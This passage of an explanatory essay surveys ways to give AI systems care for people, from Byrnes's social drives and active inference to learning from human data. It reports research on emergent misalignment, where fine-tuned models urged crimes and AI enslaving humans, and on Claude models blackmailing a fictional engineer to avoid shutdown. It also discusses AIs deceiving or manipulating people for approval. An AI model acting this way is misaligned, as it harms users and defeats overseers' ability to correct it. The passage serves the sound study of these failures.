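The left side is the value of letting the human veto the action, and the right side is the best the machine can do by itself. The two are equal when the machine is certain whether the action is good or bad, so it then has no reason to defer. The inequality also assumes that the human knows what they want and can refuse without losing anything. The simple game has only one human, so it covers only direct alignment and leaves out everyone else the machine affects.

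The roadmap by Da Costa and colleagues has a similar aim but takes more of its design from psychology. It uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's model of the world includes how things ought to go from its own point of view. The agent acts to make the world match this model and has no separate reward function. Anyone who learned another agent's world model would therefore learn its preferences too.

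On this theory, an agent's well-being is the logarithm of the probability that its own model assigns to what it experiences, and harm is the negative of that logarithm. If the climber's model assigns a probability of 0.5 to standing on the summit and 0.01 to lying at the bottom, the harm is about 0.7 at the summit and 4.6 at the bottom. Awkwardly, people who have come to expect bad treatment would seem to suffer little harm from it, unless the model separates what they hope for from what experience has taught them to expect.

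To estimate harm to someone, the machine first has to detect that an agent is present. Da Costa and colleagues would give it core knowledge as a prior, such as the assumption that only agents can affect each other at a distance. If two things react to each other without touching, at least one of them must then be an agent. The machine also needs a model of that agent's mind, and the simplest approach is to assume "you are like me" and reuse its model of itself. This saves much learning but causes errors whenever the two differ, and an AI would have no body, childhood or need for sleep. People make this mistake too. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that sympathy can lead one person to want another to have what the first would enjoy. Da Costa and colleagues therefore want the machine to learn how other minds are structured when the assumption fails.

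Caring enters through the objective. For an agent whose only aim is to keep one other agent from harm, the roadmap's formula in words is

$$\text{cost of a plan} = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity}$$

Risk is the distance between two probability distributions, one for the harm the machine predicts under the plan and one for the harm it prefers. The designer sets the preferred distribution so that low harm is much more probable than high harm. Ambiguity is how uncertain the machine would still be about the other's harm after its observations. Da Costa and colleagues expect the ambiguity term to make the machine cautious and curious, so that it would ask a person what they meant before doing anything drastic.

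A poorly chosen preferred distribution can lead the machine to choose a more dangerous plan, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the designer sets the preferred probabilities at 0.9 for little harm and 0.1 for serious harm, and that the plans are equally ambiguous. The roadmap measures risk by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A plan that leaves the climber with a 70% chance of serious harm has a risk of 1.03, and one with a 20% chance has a risk of 0.04, so the machine correctly chooses the second. But a plan that is certain to avoid serious harm has a risk of 0.11, because it matches the preferred distribution less closely than the plan with a 20% chance does. The machine would therefore reject the safe plan and accept a 20% chance of serious harm. If the designer raises the preferred probability of little harm to 0.999, the safe plan's risk falls to 0.001 and the other plan's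 rises to 0.88, so the machine chooses the safe plan.

If several people were involved, the machine would track harm to all of them together. Treating them all equally is the simplest option, though Da Costa and colleagues say this raises ethical questions beyond their paper. They present the scheme as a sketch of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. They suggest the machine would learn the other two laws, obedience and self-preservation, because disobeying people tends to harm them and a robot that no longer exists can't protect anyone.

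Obedience learned in this way would be weak. The machine would do what it thought made people better off even if they had told it not to, and it might deceive them for their own good. The roadmap proposes limiting what the machine can do until it understands people well enough. Nobody has built such an agent, because the scheme depends on an ability to learn the structure of other minds from scratch, which does not exist yet.

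### A learning part and a steering part

The explicit approach requires a place in the machine where someone can specify what a given person wants. Byrnes doubts that a human-like mind would have such a place. He prefers to ask how people come to care about each other, given that nobody wrote the concept of another person's welfare into their brains either.

Byrnes's answer, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), begins by dividing the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and learns everything it knows within one lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify in advance. It acts as the reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024)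 reports that Byrnes estimates the Learning Subsystem makes up about 96% of the brain.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk collects evidence that fits this division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions held detailed instructions produced by evolution and the cortex were a general learner. But those regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types anyway. More relevantly, researchers at Harvard have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. This looks like a social drive where Byrnes expects one, although a mouse that seeks company does not necessarily want other mice to be happy.

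However, the steering part has to reward thoughts about friends and colleagues without having concepts of either. How to connect a fixed reward to the right learned concept is a large question in itself. The case for social drives rests on the assumption that brains have somehow solved this problem and that engineers could too.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes proposes that a single circuit in the steering part produces much of human social motivation. Its output depends on whether we regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us at the time. *Social drives 1* names the four combinations.

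| How one sees the other person | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me, and to give me credit and not blame |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward gives pleasure when a friend seems pleased and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer. It also works at a distance, because in people a thought alone can trigger a reward. Byrnes gives the example of a spider. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could solve the problem by closing their eyes. It is much safer for the brain to react to the belief that a spider is nearby. For the same reason, it hurts to believe that a faraway friend is in trouble. An agent with this reward would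 want the climber to reach the top whether or not anybody was watching, and wouldn't mind who pushed it up. The two-year-olds in Hepach and colleagues' experiment seemed to have this kind of motive.

Approval Reward makes people feel pleasure when someone they admire feels good about them. Its most direct effects are that people want credit and fear blame, which can lead them to help others or to flatter them. It also explains why people follow norms, and why they follow some people's norms and not others'. For example, a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds rather than 40-year-olds.

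Byrnes also claims that this reward produces pride. People can get a little approval at any time by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he suspects that many do so thousands of times a day. Over the years, what their idols admire becomes part of how they see themselves, and they stick to it even when nobody is there to approve. In the hill example, an agent with Approval Reward would at first help because it wanted the climber's thanks, and later it might help because it was proud of being a helpful agent.

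Byrnes would copy these two rewards into a machine and leave out the two that concern enemies, perhaps by permanently setting the machine to "friend". He thinks an AI could stand up to bullies without spite, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning should be enough. He is less sure that the circuit would still work without spite, because it depends on briefly simulating what other people feel, and a machine that lacked some human emotion might simulate people badly.

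Engineers may not be able to copy human rewards accurately. Mineault and colleagues review the methods for inferring the brain's objectives from data and find them weak. Scores for how closely artificial vision networks resemble the brain have hardly changed in six years, and networks trained for quite different objectives often match brain data equally well. They also note that human rewards fade as a person gets more of them and change over a lifetime. Apart from work on how young songbirds judge their own singing, few studies have looked at how the brain encodes rewards that come from within, so an engineer copying social drives in particular would be relying on a hypothesis about how they work.

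### Curricula, prosocial algorithms and mothers

One alternative, which Mineault and colleagues call an evolutionary curriculum, is to recreate the conditions that produced social motives in animals. Artificial agents would first learn to move and to react to what they sense, then face predators and prey, then tasks that require cooperation, and then tool use. They would learn by the usual methods of deep learning, which are much faster than random mutation. Between generations, a "genomic bottleneck" would compress what they had learned into a much smaller description, from which the next generation's starting network would grow. The human genome holds about a gigabyte of data, while listing every connection in a brain could take a million times as much, so only general rules can pass through the bottleneck. The hope is that these rules would include social instincts.

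The argument for learning in stages is partly mathematical. If a good solution requires 20 correct yes-or-no choices, a blind search may have to try about a million combinations. Four known waypoints would split this into five searches of 16 combinations each, or 80 in total. This only works if somebody knows the waypoints, and nobody knows them for kindness.

Mineault and colleagues call the intended result "AI domestication" and compare it to dogs, which read human gestures well because they share basic social circuits with people. The comparison omits the thousands of years people spent breeding dogs for tameness. A curriculum that includes hunting and competition could just as well produce agents that behave like wolves, unless someone also selects the agents for tameness. The motive would also be built in only loosely, because the designers would choose the lessons but not what the agents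 came to want.

Cameron Berg, an alignment researcher, notes that many safety plans rely on a human to check what an AI does. We trust that person because of something in how their mind works, and we would be less comfortable if they were a psychopath. Berg proposes to identify the brain's "prosocial algorithms", describe them mathematically and run them in the AI. He also points out that very intelligent people don't seem to be less kind than others, so greater intelligence need not destroy prosocial motives. Critics reply that the range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the gap that might open between people and machines. They add that power often corrupts people, which suggests that much human decency depends on people having roughly equal power. One critic proposes training agents with very different amounts of computing power together to see whether the stronger ones stay kind,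 an experiment worth doing whichever proposal one favours.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, popularized the idea of building care into AI. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he argued that people could not keep superintelligent machines subservient for ever (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects advanced AI to try to survive and gain control, and the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. In his analogy, AI would be the mother and people the babies (Fortune, 2025).

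TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that Hinton made the case again that year at a meeting in New York, and that cognitive scientists disagreed about whether AI is a new kind of being or just a tool for prediction. In October, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasted a caring mother with an obedient assistant and with a tiger cub that grows up and eats its owners.

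Hinton's analogy of a mother and baby shows that a weaker party can sometimes steer a stronger one through the stronger one's motives. It is thin as an engineering proposal because it doesn't specify what reward would produce the maternal instinct. Hinton's critics could also object more strongly that mothers constantly overrule their babies, for good reason, and adults might not want to be treated like that. Byrnes has said he sees little use in adding love to an AI as a separate ingredient, because the engineering would not differ in any interesting way from that of the two rewards he already has. Asterisk is more generous, suggesting that Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's idea into a speculative research programme.

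Yann LeCun responded to Hinton in 2025 that he had been proposing something similar for years. In what he calls objective-driven AI, a system can act only to complete the objectives that people give it, within guardrails that its designers have hardwired. The two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, and simpler ones would include not running people over. He compares them to the instincts that animals evolved. His version keeps the obedience that Hinton thinks will fail, and it is closer to the explicit approach than to Byrnes's, since the system checks each plan against the guardrails before acting. But in his short list, LeCun does not explain how to specify empathy, which is much harder than specifying a rule against running people over.

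### Where the drives could go wrong

After years of studying how human drives work, Byrnes spent several months considering what would happen if someone copied Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into a very powerful AI. He argued both the pessimistic and the optimistic case, and the optimistic case did not prevail on every point.

An AI motivated only by sympathy could be dangerous. Its reward would depend on whether people feel good, so it might put everyone on a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something easier to keep happy. *Social drives 1* describes how sympathy also gives people some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to stop someone's struggle even though the struggle means a lot to them. We mostly don't do these things, and Byrnes credits Approval Reward, which makes us want to be people who respect others' wishes. He would rely on the same balance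 between sympathy and Approval Reward in a machine. Extremely strong sympathy would override all other motives and extremely weak sympathy would have no effect, so he reasons that some range in between should work. Nobody knows where that range lies, and it might shift as the machine becomes more capable, in which case a setting that looked safe in testing would not stay safe.

Sympathy may also reach too few beings or too many. People have often felt nothing for the suffering of slaves, and many feel sorry for a teddy bear. Byrnes argues that sympathy can fail to start because someone isn't thinking about the other person, or sees them as an enemy, as unimportant, as a kind of machine, or as doing fine when they are not. Sympathy Reward also makes another person's pain unpleasant, and looking away ends the unpleasantness just as surely as helping does, so an AI with this drive would have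 a standing reason not to find out how people were doing. Byrnes thinks humans look anyway partly because it feels good to be seen as compassionate and partly because anxiety forces their attention back. Da Costa and colleagues' formula has an advantage here, at least on paper, because its ambiguity term is meant to penalize ignorance of someone's harm in itself.

Byrnes would set the boundary of sympathy with detectors for human faces, voices and so on, which engineers already know how to build. He would tune them to people, not animals, arguing that an AI that cared about people would treat animals well because people want it to. That seems optimistic, given how people treat many animals now. The detectors would also not determine who counts as a friend, and people tend to favour their own group, a tendency some researchers report even in infants.

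Sympathy can also make an agent easy to exploit. If the agent acts on how people seem to feel, someone who convincingly fakes distress can get what they want from it. Sympathy may also lead the agent to relieve one person's suffering at the expense of someone who isn't present, or to comfort a person now in a way that harms them later.

The objection that troubled Byrnes most concerns Approval Reward. People may behave well because there is always some chance that others will find out if they don't. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, but when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent machine could devise lies that no human would detect, so it would never picture getting caught. It might even prefer to change people's brains so that they admired it more, since that is the surest way to win approval.

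Byrnes replies that pride works differently from the fear of exposure. People care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Examining his own honesty, Byrnes noticed that he worries about lies the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with an opinion he believes is right. He seems to be protecting a picture of himself as honest. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. His evidence is his own introspection and the example of Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power, though Lee was far less powerful than the machine Byrnes has in mind.

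Byrnes suspects that the right way to make an AI honest is to start with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, rather than a desire for approval. An AI that sought a particular person's approval would learn whatever earned it, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. An agent that loved working things out would come to admire others who did too, and Approval Reward would then make it proud of being like them. He thinks his own honesty developed roughly this way. He admits that nobody designing an honest machine from scratch would come up with such a roundabout plan, and he can't decide whether that should frighten or encourage him.

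Even a machine that takes pride in following norms could get round them by changing them. If it wants maximum bliss and also wants to respect society's values, it might nudge those values a little every year until society accepts the heroin drip. It could do this without intending to, just as human culture has drifted a long way without anybody planning it. Byrnes answers that culture drifts because no one is in charge, whereas a superintelligent AI would see where its own behaviour was leading, and its pride would make it object to slow manipulation as much as to fast. He treats the drift as a real danger but not as proof that the approach must fail. However, his answer depends on the machine regarding slow persuasion as manipulation, and people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

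### How much rests on a brain-like system

Byrnes describes many of these ideas as new to him and in need of scrutiny, and he does not present any of them as a solution. He says he expects his favourite plan to fail but likes the alternatives less. The plan is to build a truth-loving AI that would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they did not want to hear it. The neuroscience is also provisional, because nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that he thinks mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

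Byrnes also assumes a scenario in which somebody has discovered how the human cortex learns and asks him what reward function to write. This system would learn continuously, build its own model of the world and plan with it, guided by rewards throughout its life. A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting human text, and its weights normally stay fixed after training. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to reach general intelligence. Many researchers disagree, and Asterisk acknowledges that if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. A language model has already absorbed many descriptions of people caring for one another before it receives any rewards, so it doesn't start from the blank cortex that his drives are supposed to steer.

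## The case for learning social understanding from human data

People who want to build in neither a model of agents nor social drives propose that AI systems learn social understanding from human writing. In novels, court reports, advice columns and online arguments, writers explain why people did things and praise or blame them for it. A system that predicts such text well must also predict the explanations and the verdicts, so it should pick up an intuitive psychology and a sense of good and bad treatment without anybody defining "goal" or "helper" for it. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, would supply the prior.

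The historical argument for trusting general learning is that general methods tend to win in the end because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, but researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed, as Sutton (2019) observes in *The Bitter Lesson*. On that assumption, it makes sense to build in human knowledge. In chess, one of Sutton's examples, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to exploit the special structure of the game.

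Sutton's lesson counts only partly against inverse planning, which is a search through possible goals and plans and also improves with more computing power. The hand-written parts, such as Ying and colleagues' list of 36 goals, look vulnerable. The lesson is also a generalisation from past cases, so a designer can't use it to predict when learning will overtake a particular piece of built-in structure.

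### A network that learned its own prior

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, was an early attempt to learn a model of agents from behaviour alone. The researchers objected to the usual practice of modelling agents as slightly noisy planners and then inverting that model to interpret their behaviour. Their network, ToMnet, predicts what an unfamiliar agent will do next from its movements around a grid. One part of the network summarises the agent's character from past episodes, another summarises its state of mind in the present episode, and a third makes the prediction. The designers built in separate parts for character and mental state, but the network learns what those parts represent.

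The simplest experiment shows what it means to learn a prior. The agents ignored their surroundings, and each had its own fixed probabilities for five actions: four directions and staying put. In some populations, an agent nearly always repeated one favourite action. In others, agents were more erratic. If α measures how erratic the population is, an ideal Bayesian observer who has seen an agent take an action once should expect the same action next time with probability

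$$P(\text{same action again}) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + 5\alpha}$$

For α = 0.01 this is about 0.96, and for α = 3 it is 0.25. ToMnet never received the formula, but after training on 1,000 agents from one population, its predictions came close to the ideal ones. When the researchers tested it on a different population, it made about the same errors as a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior, so the accuracy of a learned prior depends on the agents it was learned from.

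In later experiments, ToMnet inferred the goals of agents that planned, and how they balanced penalties against rewards. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it, and a child has to say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents that could see only part of their grid, and it learned to predict that an agent would act on an outdated belief without being told that beliefs can be false. However, all its agents lived in small grids, and the poor results of neural networks in *AGENT* and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark suggest that this kind of learning transfers badly when the training data are narrow. Supporters of learning can answer that human text and video cover a wide range of situations.

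### Language models on theory-of-mind tests

General language models now do well on many theory-of-mind tests, though this may not show understanding. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* whose title reports that language models reach adult human performance on higher-order tasks, which involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

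*OmniToM* (2026) asks models to spell out characters' beliefs, and scores them on several aspects of each belief, such as its content and its source. On false-belief stories, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90, depending on the aspect, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash between 87 and 96. Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 55 on an aspect where GPT-5 scored 89. Besides size, reasoning before answering can also help. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested whether models that reason first cope better with variations, by adding new prompts to established psychological tests.

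Two models can also reach their answers differently. *DialToM* (2026) asks models to forecast how a conversation will continue, given a profile of a speaker's mental states, such as beliefs and desires. Claude Opus 4.8 graded 50 pairs of reasoning traces, each with one from Gemini 3 Pro and one from GPT-5, without being told which model wrote which. Gemini's traces scored higher on all four criteria, including how many of the mental states they used. GPT-5 often chose an option that merely matched the general topic, and five of its traces didn't engage with the speaker's profile at all.

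The evidence is thinner for scenes that a model has to watch. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, people answered 93% of questions about video and text correctly, clearly ahead of every model tested in 2025. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how limited such tests were. MMToM-QA, one of the best known, shows a single character looking for objects in a simulated home, and MuMA-ToM has two characters but only three social goals. The closest test to the infants' hill scene is Ying and colleagues' set of moving shapes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched people's much less closely than those of a program with built-in planning and physics. Newer models may do better, but for now the case for learning is weakest here. Written accounts of people helping each other are plentiful, but they may not teach a system to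 recognize help in the movement of simple shapes.

Researchers have begun to test moral judgement alongside these skills. *CoMMET* (2026) uses one set of illustrated stories to test seven models on moral reasoning and seven kinds of mental state. But a model that correctly identifies who is to blame has only predicted people's verdicts, and might still do the same wrong itself. To find out whether learned verdicts are connected to conduct, researchers have to change a model's conduct and see what else changes.

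### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered, more or less by accident, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained security holes. The retrained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued that AI should enslave humans.

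Insecure code is only one of many triggers of emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, so it can't be only the loss of a learned habit of refusing.

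The most informative variant used reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples gives a model thousands of words to imitate, and some general malice might be hidden in them, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a score. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow fields, and it too became broadly misaligned. They suggest that a score was enough because the model already had a representation of bad conduct that the reward could activate. o3-mini's written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

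Bayes' rule shows how such a jump could happen, although training a network is not literally Bayesian updating. Suppose a pretrained model treats the adviser in a conversation as one of three characters. The priors and likelihoods below are invented.

| Character | Prior | Chance of a bad answer about cars | Probability after three bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful adviser | 0.9989 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
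| Malicious adviser | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Good adviser, except about cars | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The last two characters explain the bad answers equally well. The malicious adviser is the more probable explanation because it was ten times as plausible beforehand, perhaps because human writing contains many villains and few people who are malicious only about cars. If this is roughly what happens, emergent misalignment is evidence about the prior that a model acquires in pretraining. Nobody labelled bad car advice and bank robbery as belonging together, yet the model treats them as signs of the same sort of person. If it had learned separate rules for each topic, training on bad car advice would not have made its answers about money harmful.

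### What the researchers found inside

Wang and colleagues looked for this character in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice. They then steered the model by strengthening or weakening one feature at a time and observed how its answers changed.

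The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model's answers still looked harmless. Several of the other strong features responded to sarcasm and to satirical bad advice.

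The same pattern appears in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After training on bad medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned Gemma 3 model raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Training on bad advice also suppressed features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

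Bad training seems to push a model away from its notion of good conduct without erasing it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41%. The researchers had found a direction in the original model's activity that corresponded to honesty. Pushing the damaged model's activity in that direction raised its honesty score from 46% to as much as 79%, above the original's 56%. The rate of misaligned answers fell by only about half, so dishonesty was only part of what had gone wrong.

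It would be tidy if all this came down to one internal dial for good and bad. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give good reasons to doubt it. They trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on topics outside the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

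$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A behaviour that went from 50% of answers to 70%, for example, would score 0.4. On average, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Qwen's score may be so low because the training had less effect on it than on the other models. In 48 of its 64 layers, the training method did not change the part that combines information from different words.

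Most earlier studies summed up a model's misalignment in one number. Domingues and colleagues found that this number tracks the overall size of the change fairly well. But when two retrained models had the same number, they still differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour in 68% of cases. Training on one dataset of insecure code produced a score of zero on the usual questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18. These results fit a loose family of bad characters better than a single scale of misalignment. Characters such as the liar and the bully are distinct, but they have enough in common that training on one kind of harm brings in others.

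Two further results concern where the characters come from. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards. This suggests that pretraining partly determines where a model will go wrong. Vetter and colleagues traced the harmful features to a million web pages and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those pages did not reliably make them misaligned. Training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did, so training on a villain's replies apparently has a different effect from training on text about villains.

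### Pretraining text as a prior

Text about AI might be a special case, because a model that plays an AI assistant can take it as a description of its own role. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch on data that differed only in its material about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned option in situations where an AI could, for example, avoid being shut down or make its successor loyal to itself.

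| Material about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices | On topics with no matching added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference persisted after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

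These small models chose between two written options, so the results are more direct evidence of what they predict an AI assistant would do than of what they would do with real power. The two are closely connected, though, because a language model acts by writing what it predicts the assistant would write.

The added documents combine learning with building in. The researchers decided what a good AI would do in each situation and then generated millions of documents to match, much as McCoy and Griffiths wrote down a prior and drew languages from it. Those decisions count as built in because the researchers made them in advance, but the understanding of people that the documents relied on was learned from ordinary text.

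### Teaching judgement by explanation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, openly relies on that learned understanding. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), a long document that it uses in training. Axios reported in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that the previous version consisted of explicit principles. The new one mostly explains reasons. Anthropic kept a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping with a biological attack, and otherwise asks the model to weigh the situation as a sensible and caring person would. The document treats moral intuitions as evidence even when nobody can justify them systematically.

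The reasoning behind this resembles the lesson of emergent misalignment, that narrow training can change a model's whole character. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when people talk about their feelings, even when that doesn't help them. Askell and colleagues worry that the model would learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. If narrow training changes the whole character anyway, a designer may as well try to describe the character they want.

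In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations work better than examples alone. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. To address this, the researchers built "honeypots", scenarios that offer an AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting the temptation. The rate of misaligned actions in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.

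In an even better training set, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, with no temptations for the AI itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misaligned actions rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Further reinforcement learning did not undo the benefits.

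This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply what it learned from advising others to its own actions, which question-and-answer tests don't establish. But it comes from a company testing its own models on scenarios it largely designed. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that their checks cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations.

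### Objections and replies

A language model has learned to write the hinderer's part as well as the helper's, so its good judgement may belong to just one of the characters it can play. Anthropic's results support this worry. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when they asked what it believed and what Claude believed. The reply is that training can improve all of these characters. The stories about admirable AIs were meant to change how the model predicts AIs in general will behave, so that whatever character it falls back on is decent. This seems to help, but a gap remains. An agent with Byrnes's Sympathy Reward would not have this gap in the same form, because the reward would not depend on which character the agent was playing.

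A learned conscience can also be trained away with only a few thousand examples of bad advice. Defenders point out that the damage is just as easy to repair, since Wang and colleagues used only 120 examples of secure code to restore the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question such quick recoveries in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. Forty good examples seemed to correct it, and it stayed corrected when the bad advice returned. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could be corrupted again. Even an easy repair would help only if someone noticed the damage.

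The objection also applies to some built-in priors. If a designer puts a model of agents into a network's starting weights, later training can overwrite it. A reward function outside the learned part is safer from the agent's own learning, but a person can still edit it.

Human data also contain human prejudice. Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that made the model lecture people about how men and women ought to behave. Stories about murderous computers add another kind of bias. Tice and colleagues got a 14-point improvement by removing discussion of AI, which suggests that this bias affects models. One reply is that built-in priors carry their writers' assumptions too, and that developers can at least inspect, filter and add to data. Anthropic tries to correct for bias by asking for conduct that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as reasonable, although Askell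 and colleagues concede that this aim is not fully neutral.

Some human biases may be worth keeping. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) argue that biases help people trust one another and guess more quickly what others will think or do. Even an AI without such biases would have to allow for them when predicting people's behaviour.

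## Whether infants have an inborn judgement of helpers and hinderers

People who would let an AI learn everything from human data don't need infants to be born with any knowledge of others. The two built-in views depend much more on infants to show that a mind can start with such structure. Infants provide a precedent in nature for a built-in model of agents if they expect others to pursue goals efficiently, and for built-in social motives if they favour the helper on the hill before anybody could have taught them to. The evidence that infants expect efficient action has held up considerably better than the evidence for an untaught preference for helpers.

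### Expectations about goals

The psychologist Amanda Woodward published the classic test of how infants understand goals in 1998. An infant watches a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys, for up to 14 trials. Then the toys swap places, and the hand either reaches to a new place for the same toy or follows its old path to the other toy. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the hand took the other toy, as Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) recount in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. They seemed to expect the person to keep wanting the same toy. Infants did not show this pattern when a rod reached instead of a hand.

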